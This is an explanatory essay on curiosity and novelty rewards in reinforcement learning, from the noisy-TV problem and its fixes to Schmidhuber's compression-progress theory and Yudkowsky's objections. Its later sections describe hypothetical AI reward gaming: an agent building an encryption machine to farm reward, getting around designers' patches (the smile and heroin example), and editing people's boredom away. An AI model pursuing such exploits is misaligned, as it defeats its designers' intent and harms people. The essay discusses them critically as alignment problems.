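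Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In Breakout, for instance, breaking bricks earns points and produces patterns that are harder to predict. Losing all lives restores the familiar starting wall, so the curious agent learns to stay alive. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity helped little.

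### A television in the maze

None of the games showed the problem with noise, so Burda and colleagues built an environment to demonstrate it. They started from a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent begins in the room farthest from the goal, can move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing, and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. An agent trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

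Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested random features and inverse dynamics features, and the television drastically slowed learning with both. They show the slowdown in learning curves but don't give a single number for it. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

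### Ignorance and randomness

Prediction errors come from ignorance, which learning removes, and from randomness, which it doesn't. Compare a lamp that lights up every time the agent presses a switch with a fair coin. Suppose the model starts with no opinion about the lamp and, after $n$ presses that all lit it, gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to its lighting again. The surprise, in bits, is then

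$$\log_2 \frac{n+2}{n+1}$$

The surprise is 1 bit on the first press, 0.58 on the second and 0.01 on the hundredth, so the agent earns 10 bits over 1,000 presses. Each coin toss gives even a perfect model 1 bit of surprise, so the agent earns 1,000 bits from 1,000 tosses and another 1,000 bits from the next 1,000.

Burda and colleagues state that with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of what comes next. The agent therefore seeks the situation with the highest entropy, which is a screen of static for an agent that predicts pixels.

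An event doesn't have to be truly random to have this effect. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model, or missing information also produces prediction errors that never go away. Well-encrypted text, for example, would be as unpredictable as static to a small network.

### Two tests of the repairs

Recent papers have tested several fixes against noise under equal conditions. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell shows the agent a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same screen, while in the other half, every visit brings a new random one. A model learns to predict the screen from the agent's position. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the half with fixed screens. A lower error means that the agent explored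 more usefully.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable cells |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fixed random network, reading the screen | 6.84 |
| Fixed random network, reading the position | 2.22 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

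A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} = 7.07$. The agent with the plain curiosity reward spent nearly all its time among the random cells, and its model ended up no more accurate than that.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) used MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

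| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

### Features the agent can affect

Inverse dynamics features come from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). A network learns them by predicting the agent's action, so they only need to encode what helps with that prediction. Static that plays on a screen regardless of what the agent does doesn't help, so the features can leave it out, and the agent then gets no reward for watching it.

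This protection fails when the agent causes the noise. If a new picture appears only when the agent changes the channel, encoding the picture helps the network predict the action. That probably explains why this method lost 86% of its coverage in MountainCar, the largest loss among the seven methods Hou and colleagues compared. The same explanation fits the maze, where the agent controlled the television. Even without noise, the features may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

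### A fixed random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) changed what the agent has to predict. They pass the current observation through a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the target contains no randomness. The agent with random features in the maze instead had to predict an embedding of the *next* observation, which depended on the television.

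The method relies on the trained network being imperfect. If it copied the random network exactly, it would make no errors, and the agent would get no reward even in places it had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits by training the copying network mostly on zeros. Its error on another digit fell as it saw more examples of that digit, so the error does measure unfamiliarity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, where earlier methods had found about half.

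The correct answer for each input is fixed, but the inputs can still be random, and every frame of static is one that the network has never seen. In the grid experiment, the reward worked when the networks received the agent's position as input, but failed almost as badly as plain curiosity when they received the screen. The choice of input determines which differences count as new, much as the choice of kernel determined which differences counted for the Vendi Score.

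*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that had this reward with one that learns only to reach a goal. In a grid with a noisy television, the agent with the random-network reward spent two to four times as much time in the television's room. The noise reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. It also visited 91% of the grid's 371 states, while the other agent visited 36%. But the noise had added states to the grid, so anyone who judged exploration by coverage would have preferred the agent that spent more time in the room with the noise.

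### Counting visits

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count visits. If the agent has visited a state $n$ times, the reward is $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $1/\sqrt{n}$, three rooms with 100, 25 and 4 visits give rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent heads for the last one.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that an agent with this reward eventually stops learning, because maximizing the entropy of its visits leads it to visit every reachable state equally often. They accept the measure in restricted settings where the agent can encounter every object many times. An even spread over states has the same weakness as an even spread over the square, since the agent spends as much time at a blank wall as at a locked door.

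Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that entropy depends on how objects are grouped, and the same is true of visit counts. If two different screens are two different states, every frame of static is a first visit and earns the full reward of 1, forever. The 200-pixel screens in Bhaskara and Wang's grid could take $2^{200}$ forms. If states differ only by the agent's position, the static earns no more reward than any other cell. In most video games nearly every frame is unique, so the agent needs a model that groups similar frames before it can count visits.

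In the grid, counting did much worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang explain that counting spreads visits over the cells whether or not there is anything to learn in them, but this can't be the whole explanation. A perfectly even spread would put half of all steps in the learnable cells, more than the 42.6% that the randomly moving agent spent there in its last 5,000 steps, so the counting agent probably never got close to an even spread.

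### Learning progress

Learning progress rewards the agent for the improvement in its predictions and ignores how large the error is. If $e(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on what the agent just saw, and $e(\theta_{t+1})$ is the error on the same thing after one training update, the reward is

$$e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1})$$

The agent gets reward from the lamp only while its model is learning about it. The agent should get none from the coin, because nobody gets better at predicting it. Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in 1991 and later developed the idea into a general goal of compressing experience.

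This one-step version has a flaw, which the lamp and the coin also show. Suppose the model uses the same learning rule as before and has seen 100 presses that all lit the lamp and 100 tosses with 50 heads. Learning from one more press lowers its surprise at that press by 0.00014 bits. Learning from one more toss, say heads, lowers its surprise at that toss by 0.014 bits, because the model shifts slightly toward whatever it just saw. The coin therefore appears to offer a hundred times as much progress as the lamp, although the model has learned nothing useful about the next toss. This false progress shrinks as tosses accumulate, but it helps explain why one-step learning progress did worse than random movement in the grid.

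Hou and colleagues avoid the flaw by testing the model on observations it hasn't trained on yet. A separate network estimates how large an error the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is that estimate minus the current version's error. For a coin flip, the two are equal on average, so the average reward is zero. Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, the amount that new data changes the model's beliefs. But they prove only that the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and that each is zero when the other is, so a larger reward can come with a smaller gain.

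The experiments are encouraging but not decisive. In MountainCar, learning progress lost only 12% of its coverage to noise, the least of any method. But four of the six other methods covered more ground without noise. With noise, learning progress covered 67.0% against 61.0% for model disagreement, a lead smaller than its own variation between runs. In a three-room maze where one action showed the agent a random photograph, learning progress covered 1,340 of 2,176 places, more than any other method. It also scored best in four of six Atari games with a similar action.

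Bhaskara and Wang base their version of the reward on the model's improvement on everything the agent has seen, not just the latest step. The improvements on any one cell add up to the total drop in its error. If the model's error on a cell is 7 at the first visit and 0.5 at the end of training, the improvements in between must total 6.5. The reward for a visit can therefore be the current error minus the error that will remain at the end. That final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it.

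The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. If the estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps returning there, and each visit gives the critic another example to learn from. The agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95.3% when it used the true noise level instead of the critic's estimate. Bhaskara and Wang note that they tested only a small grid, where random movement is a strong baseline because there are no obstacles.

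Learning progress has other limits:

- A pattern too hard for the model looks the same as noise. Bhaskara and Wang consider it efficient to skip such patterns, but an agent that does so never studies anything it can't already begin to learn.
- If an environment changes and the model gets worse, the usual formula gives a negative reward for a place where there is something to relearn. This may be one reason to prefer the version that Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, which counts the size of a change in either direction.
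- The agent knows its progress only after making the effort to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a system choosing what to study next needs a forecast, and that forecasts are hard to learn because an object stops being interesting once the system has learned it.

It also rewards anything learnable. In the grid, the agent succeeds by memorizing 450 fixed patterns of black and white pixels, which are no more useful than the random ones.

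### People and random pictures

Several studies report that people also respond to learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that participants stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. The same group found in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) that 102 four-year-olds chose games that were newer to them and offered more progress.

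But people don't reliably avoid noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let 382 people choose among four guessing games about what cartoon monsters like to eat. In one game the answers were random. People who could play as they liked spent 23.4% of their turns on it, about what chance would give. People told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 36.9%, more than on any other game. They seem to have practiced where they scored worst. The models that best predicted people's choices included both learning progress and the share of correct answers.

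Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, ran an experiment closer to the television. Participants clicked through linked pictures to find one of three prizes worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to find a prize five times. A short path led to a prize. A side branch led to a set of 50 pictures, where two of the three buttons brought up another of them at random and the third led back to the path. The researchers arranged the links so that each person could in practice find only one of the prizes.

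The 57 people in the analysis kept returning to the random pictures. Those who had found the 2-franc prize had a reason to keep looking, but they could have worked out that the branch led nowhere, and their searches were no shorter in the last round than in the second. Some who had already found the 4-franc prize also went back. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the entire path to the prize, so ignorance of the layout doesn't explain why people kept returning.

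Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted computer models to the participants' choices. A model in which people seek rarely visited pictures fitted better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. Such people would keep being drawn to the random branch, because visits there are spread over 50 pictures and each one stays rare. The 50 pictures were interchangeable, but counting each one separately made one uninformative place look like 50 unexplored ones, just as the botanist's ten labels made a pine wood look diverse.

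The researchers compare the branch to endless scrolling on social media. They caution that their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, summarizes behavior and may not describe how people decide. Participants could press a button for another picture, just as the agent in the maze could change the channel, so the result doesn't show that people would sit and watch static.

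## Novelty as the goal of a powerful AI: Schmidhuber's proposal and Yudkowsky's objections

The agent in the maze could only watch a television that researchers had put there. A far more capable agent could build whatever device gave it the most reward for novelty. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that a reward for learning progress explains curiosity, science and art. In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a simple machine that would earn this reward without any science or art.

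### A reward for bits saved

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter description of the whole record. When it finds one, it gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved, and a learning algorithm picks the actions likely to bring more of this reward. Let $h$ be the record so far and $C(p, h)$ the number of bits needed to store it with compressor $p$, counting the length of the compressor. The reward for a better compressor is then

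$$C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, requires testing the old and new compressors on the same record, including the newest observations.

Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 falling apples, each as 100 positions of 10 bits, for a total of a million bits. After it works out the law of gravity, it can store the start of each fall in 20 bits and the small deviations from the law in 3 bits per position. Each fall then takes 320 bits instead of 1,000, so the robot's reward is 680,000 bits minus the length of the law. The next apple brings no reward, because the robot can already compress its fall. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large gain a discovery and gives gravity as an example.

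An agent in a dark room gets no reward because its record of what it observes is already as short as possible. An agent watching static should also get none, because its record can't be shortened, although agents trained with learning-progress rewards only approximate this.

### What Schmidhuber claims it explains

Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. The most beautiful of several comparable things, to a given observer, is the one that observer can describe in the fewest bits. A thing is interesting only while the number of bits needed is still falling. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen takes few bits, which he says explains why many people prefer faces like their own. A listener choosing the next song avoids both the one heard ten times in a row and the one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, and looks for something in between. He extends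 the theory to infants' play, pure mathematics, dance and jokes. He also applies it to consciousness, which he sees as a by-product of the compressor having a code for the agent itself, because the agent is involved in everything it observes.

The 2008 paper presents these readings of familiar examples as consequences of the theory to be tested. In a live report on Schmidhuber's talk of 3 October 2009, The New Atlantis (2009) objected that simple equations for fractals may lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, but people admire the painting and not the equations. The objection doesn't quite apply to the theory, which attributes the pleasure to the viewer's learning and not to having a formula. The theory has more trouble explaining why people return for decades to pictures and songs they know by heart, since it implies that their interest should have run out.

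### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

That talk was part of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The best first-hand account of what followed is in *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a lecture Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in May 2016, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He recalls that Schmidhuber offered "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the only goal anyone needs to program into an advanced AI. In the question period, Yudkowsky replied that the way to maximize this goal is to build a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

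Yudkowsky told this story from memory, for laughs, more than six years later, and his account includes no answer from Schmidhuber. The New Atlantis describes the talk as presenting a theory of human intelligence and doesn't mention the exchange. Schmidhuber's papers are also more modest than the proposal Yudkowsky remembers. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber grants that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he presents curiosity as a built-in aid. He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat."

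The counterexample holds whatever Schmidhuber said that day. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a nearly identical counterexample to Steve Rayhawk, who described it to him in 2009, and thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing it. Adding an outside goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If a designer simply adds a reward for that goal to the original reward, and a cured disease is worth 1,000, the agent gets far more from one long encrypted stream.

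### Working through the machine

The machine draws a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million 1s, and prints the result. Without the key, the output looks like a million coin tosses, so the agent has to store all million bits. Then the machine prints the key. The agent can now replace the million bits with a program that regenerates them from the key. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the record shrinks from 1,000,256 bits to 10,256, and the reward is 990,000. The reward for the second block is a million because the agent already has the program.

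No other source of data can give the agent much more reward per bit observed than the machine does. Each observed bit adds at most one bit to the record, and the agent can save that bit only once, so its total reward can't exceed the number of bits it has observed. From the second block on, the machine yields a reward of 1,000,000 for every 1,000,256 bits observed, or 99.97% of the maximum. The apples yielded at most 68%, and that share halves if the robot watches another thousand fall, because they add observed bits but no reward. An agent that maximizes this reward would therefore watch the machine instead of studying physics.

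The machine's output meets every condition in the theory. It looked irregular but contained a regularity, which the agent learned and used to shorten its record. However, the agent learned only a randomly chosen number, which describes one block and gives no information about any other. The law of gravity, by contrast, describes the apples that have already fallen and also predicts how the next one will fall. Schmidhuber's case for compression depends on his argument that a short explanation of the past usually reflects some repeating regularity that helps to predict the future. That is usually true in nature but not in the machine's output, so this is an extremal Goodhart effect, and the agent itself created the extreme conditions.

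Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate a general problem. When people imagine what would maximize a proposed goal, they mostly think of things they would like, such as science and music, and overlook encryption machines because nobody wants one. An AI that searches more possibilities than its designers, or merely different ones, can find the option they missed.

### Whether the trick repeats

The agent can collect this reward forever only under some definitions of a compressor. In his 2010 paper, Schmidhuber treats a compressor as a program that reproduces the record and stores in raw form any data that arrive after the program has finished. Under that definition, every new block takes up a million bits until its key arrives, and every key saves a million bits.

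A compressor could instead be a general procedure that also handles new data. After a few rounds it would contain the rule "apply each key to the block before it" and would shrink a new block as soon as the key appeared. The agent would then get no reward, because the procedure itself had not improved.

To keep receiving reward, the agent would need a machine that uses a new cipher for each block. Describing a cipher might take 10,000 bits, so the reward per block would fall only from 1,000,000 to 990,000. A procedure that tried every program it had ever observed on every other part of the record would defeat this machine too, but the computation required grows with every observation.

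A better forecast of progress makes the problem worse. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue in *Position* that past compression progress can in principle signal future discovery, and they treat this signal as what makes something interesting. If a machine has yielded a million bits of progress on each of a hundred blocks, then under the first definition the agent would be right to expect another million from the next block.

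### Random keys and deep mathematics

A defender of Schmidhuber might say that random keys are dull compared with deep mathematics, and that an agent looking for large compressions would turn to mathematics. One possible source of such compression is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program written by coin tosses eventually stops. Its first 20 binary digits contain enough information to determine which programs of up to 20 bits ever stop. Suppose the agent has a table that records, for each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, whether it is a program that stops. The agent could replace the table with those 20 digits and a short program.

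That would be an astonishing discovery, but its reward would be at most about a million bits, the same as for one block from the machine. No general method can compute the digits of Ω, while the machine can print a new key as fast as its printer runs. An agent rewarded equally for both would choose the machine. The digits of Ω themselves would also earn no reward, because no program much shorter than $n$ bits can produce the first $n$ of them, so the agent would have to treat them as static. A mathematician might well prefer Ω, but the reward doesn't account for that preference.

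### Whether the agent deceives itself

Another defense concerns wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. If wireheading threatens every goal, it seems unfair to count it against compression progress in particular.

But the encryption machine involves no tampering. If engineers sealed the agent's sensors and reward counter so well that it couldn't alter them, they would solve wireheading, yet the agent would still build the machine, and the counter would correctly record the number of bits saved. An agent whose sealed counter recorded cured patients would have no reason to build one.

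The agent has to let the machine choose the key in secret, because if the agent chose it, it could describe the block from the start and would earn nothing. An engineer might therefore withhold reward for any regularity that the agent arranged to find. But scientists also set up experiments whose results they don't know, and Schmidhuber wants to reward agents for creating patterns as well as for discovering them. The rule would have to distinguish an experiment from an encryption machine, and to do that the engineer needs the same judgment of what is worth learning that compression progress was supposed to replace.

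### Limited and unlimited computing power

Looks examined how the trick depends on the agent's computing power. An agent with unlimited power doesn't need the key, because it can store the first few hundred bits of the block and a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces them. If only length counts, this description is about as short as one that contains the key, so revealing the key earns the agent almost no reward.

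Schmidhuber's 2010 paper also offers a penalty that includes running time, in which halving the time is worth one bit. Trying all $2^{256}$ keys then adds about 264 bits to the penalty. Looks estimates that the key would save only about the logarithm of its own length, which is 8 bits here. Counting both the stored bits and the search gives a saving of about 250 bits. Both savings are far smaller than the million-bit reward.

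No physical agent can run that search, because there are about $10^{77}$ keys, and a computer that tried $10^{18}$ every second would need about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years to try them all. Schmidhuber intended his theory for agents with limited computing power, and Looks points out that these are the agents the trick works on.

A very weak learner is safe from it for a different reason. A small network can't learn to run the cipher even when given the key, so it still can't compress the block and should lose interest. Agents are at risk if they can run a cipher but can't break it. This is true of any computer with ordinary encryption software, and it would be true of a powerful AI.

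A weak learner can still get stuck on a machine whose patterns are easier to learn. To show that learning from intrinsic reward is possible, Schmidhuber describes a world of red and blue boxes. Each blue box contains white noise, and each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box. This is sensible while somebody else supplies the boxes, but if the agent could make red boxes itself, it would never have to look at anything else.

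### Weighting the data

Looks proposes that the reward should depend on what the data are about. Designers would give zero weight to compressing pseudorandom sequences and positive weight to compressing books or pictures of human faces. He concedes that this is less elegant. He adds that people overvalue immediate rewards, so they also like experiences that stop them from using up the reward too fast.

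With these weights, the encryption machine earns nothing, but a slightly different machine could get around them. It could write novels by using a generator with a hidden 256-bit key to pick each word from 1,024 that fit the sentence. Each choice carries 10 bits, so a 100,000-word novel carries a million. Even a compressor that already knows English can't shorten the novel much until the machine reveals the key. The novel would pass any simple test for being a book, so it would get a book's weight, and the agent would fill a library with text that a program picked at random.

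If the designers added a weight for good prose, the agent would look for text that scores well on that measure. Yudkowsky calls the general pattern a nearest unblocked strategy. His example is an AI that must produce smiles. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, and once it becomes more capable, it alters people's brains to produce their own opiates.

### A future full of distinct states

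People might instead ask a powerful AI to fill the future with as many different scenes as possible. Suppose the AI counts two scenes as different if any physical detail differs, and it starts with a pleasant dinner among friends. If each of 300 specks of dust on the tablecloth can lie on either side of a thread, the dinner has $2^{300}$ versions, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so the AI would run out of matter long before it had made every version.

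A thousand dinners that differ only in their dust score 1,000, and so would a thousand quite different occasions, so the AI's choice depends on which takes fewer resources. Suppose designing a scene takes 10 units of resources and staging it takes 1, and the AI has 1,000 units. It can produce 90 scenes if it designs each one afresh, or 990 if it designs one dinner and moves the dust.

Leinster and Cobbold's formula, which accounts for similarity between species, would prevent this. If any two versions of the dinner have a similarity of 0.99, all $2^{300}$ together count as at most about 1.01 scenes. But someone has to choose the 0.99 and explain why the conversation matters and the dust doesn't. Yudkowsky's writing on boredom is partly an attempt to explain this. He observes that playing one level of a video game over and over is no less repetitive if the pixels have slightly different shades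 each time. Beings who noticed every shade might never get bored, but to us their civilization would seem to do the same thing forever.

### Peer and the table legs

*Complex Novelty*, by Yudkowsky, starts with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he proved new results in group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. A program called his exoself assigns him a new passion at random intervals. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones.

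In Yudkowsky's own account, fun depends on learning. A worthwhile problem is neither trivial nor impossible, and solving it teaches something that makes later problems easier. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube, for example, has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed. A second scrambled cube may still be fun, but it can't teach that again, and larger cubes teach less than the first one did. Each lesson makes similar problems less fun and makes some previously impossible problems solvable.

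Yudkowsky offers a loose argument that even an immortal would never run out of lessons, based on a puzzle called the Busy Beaver. The puzzle is to find the largest number of steps a simple computing machine with $N$ internal states can run, from a blank start, before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states the answer is 47,176,870, which was only a conjecture when he wrote, and for six it has at least 2,880 digits. No single program can compute the answer for every $N$. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that there is an infinite series of insights, none of which anyone could derive from the earlier ones, though he calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

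Yudkowsky also specifies the level at which novelty should occur. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an early version of his account, he imagines a woman named Carol who carries out by hand each step of a computation that amounts to a brilliant mind enjoying itself. Carol would soon be bored, but the mind would not. He concludes that minds may reasonably exempt their lowest-level operations from boredom. He later exempted the highest levels too, such as learning from evidence or caring about other minds, which he thought people shouldn't tire of any more than of breathing. Novelty belongs in the middle, in the stories, problems and relationships that the low levels make possible. On this view, moving dust on a tablecloth adds nothing, because the difference is at the wrong level.

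Readers objected in comments on the essay. One directly challenged the Busy Beaver argument, saying that solving yet another random mathematical problem is no better than carving yet another table leg. Yudkowsky had already partly conceded the point. He imagines someone who would not be excited to spend eternity on slightly larger machines, and answers that novelty is only one of the things missing from Peer's life.

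Another reader defended the carving by saying that the 89,402nd piece of wood might have insects in it, and the carver would then have to revise his whole theory of table legs. A third said that people may enjoy making four legs for a table without having to justify it as education. Many people play the same racing game thousands of times. Yudkowsky could answer that they notice finer and finer details of the game, but Peer could say the same about wood. If such details count as novelty, Yudkowsky has to accept the table legs. Otherwise he has to condemn harmless pleasures that many people would want to keep.

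### Boredom that a mind could edit away

Yudkowsky doesn't think every intelligent agent gets bored. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for the best way to make them and then use it forever, because it would explore only to find better methods. He therefore regards the wish for novelty as a human value that evolution produced, not as something that comes with intelligence.

But if boredom is only one feature of a mind, a mind can remove it. Peer did something close to this when he altered himself to find table legs fascinating. An AI required to make every life feel novel to the person living it could alter everyone in the same way, which would take far fewer resources than supplying new problems.

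In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky excludes this solution by requiring novelty as judged by a mind whose novelty detectors are intact. But he allows other edits, such as exempting low-level operations from boredom and letting people remove the feeling that an emotion is fake because they could switch it off. He separates good edits from bad ones by asking whether they are "philosophically acceptable," but gives no general test for that.

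Some readers saw no reason to exclude a life like Peer's. One wrote that endless pleasure horrified him less than an eternity of proving theorems that don't improve his life. If the experience is all that matters, Peer's life is a good one, and people need variety only because they happen to get bored. But measuring whether the inhabitants are bored is the wrong test if variety matters for its own sake.

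An AI could instead use present-day human boredom as its standard and refuse to edit it. But on Yudkowsky's account, smarter minds generalize faster, so they see two problems as "the same" where people see different ones. A standard fixed at the human level would count things as varied that these minds find repetitive. The AI would also need a working model of the standard to score possible futures, and that model would be open to the same kind of attack as the image measure DreamSim.

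### Writing the account as a measure

Yudkowsky gives no formula, and in *Singularity Fun Theory* he admits that he lacks the mathematics to show how the supply of fun grows with intelligence. But he remarks in *Complex Novelty* that an insight makes future problems easier, and that a deep insight does this for many of them. A designer could start from this remark and score an insight by how much work it saves on other problems.

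This score correctly rates the encryption machine low, because the key to one block saves no work on anything else, whereas the law of gravity helps with apples, cannonballs and moons. But a powerful AI controls which problems exist. It could build a million locked boxes that all open by one arbitrary trick, let someone discover the trick, and then build another million with a new one. Each trick would be new to its discoverer and useful a million times, and nobody could derive it from the earlier ones. These boxes would score higher than Schmidhuber's red boxes but would be no more worthwhile.

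People could prevent this by listing in advance the problems that count, but then the list would contain all the judgment about what is worth doing, and the supply of novelty would run out once someone solved the last problem. Machines like those in the Busy Beaver puzzle would supply new problems forever without anyone having to invent them. An AI that maximized insights into such problems might fill the future with minds studying slightly larger machines, which is the life Yudkowsky imagined someone refusing.

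A designer could add further conditions from the 2002 essay, for instance that rewards should come at several levels of a problem at once and never for subproblems drawn from a small fixed set. Each condition would exclude some bad futures. But in the lecture that MIRI published, Yudkowsky warns against this approach, because he expects a goal that depends on a handful of patches to fail once the system becomes smart enough to get around them. He also tells his audience not to look for the one true goal to program into an AI. His account of boredom gives people reasons to reject a future full of table legs or rearranged dust, but nobody has yet turned it into a score that an AI could safely maximize.
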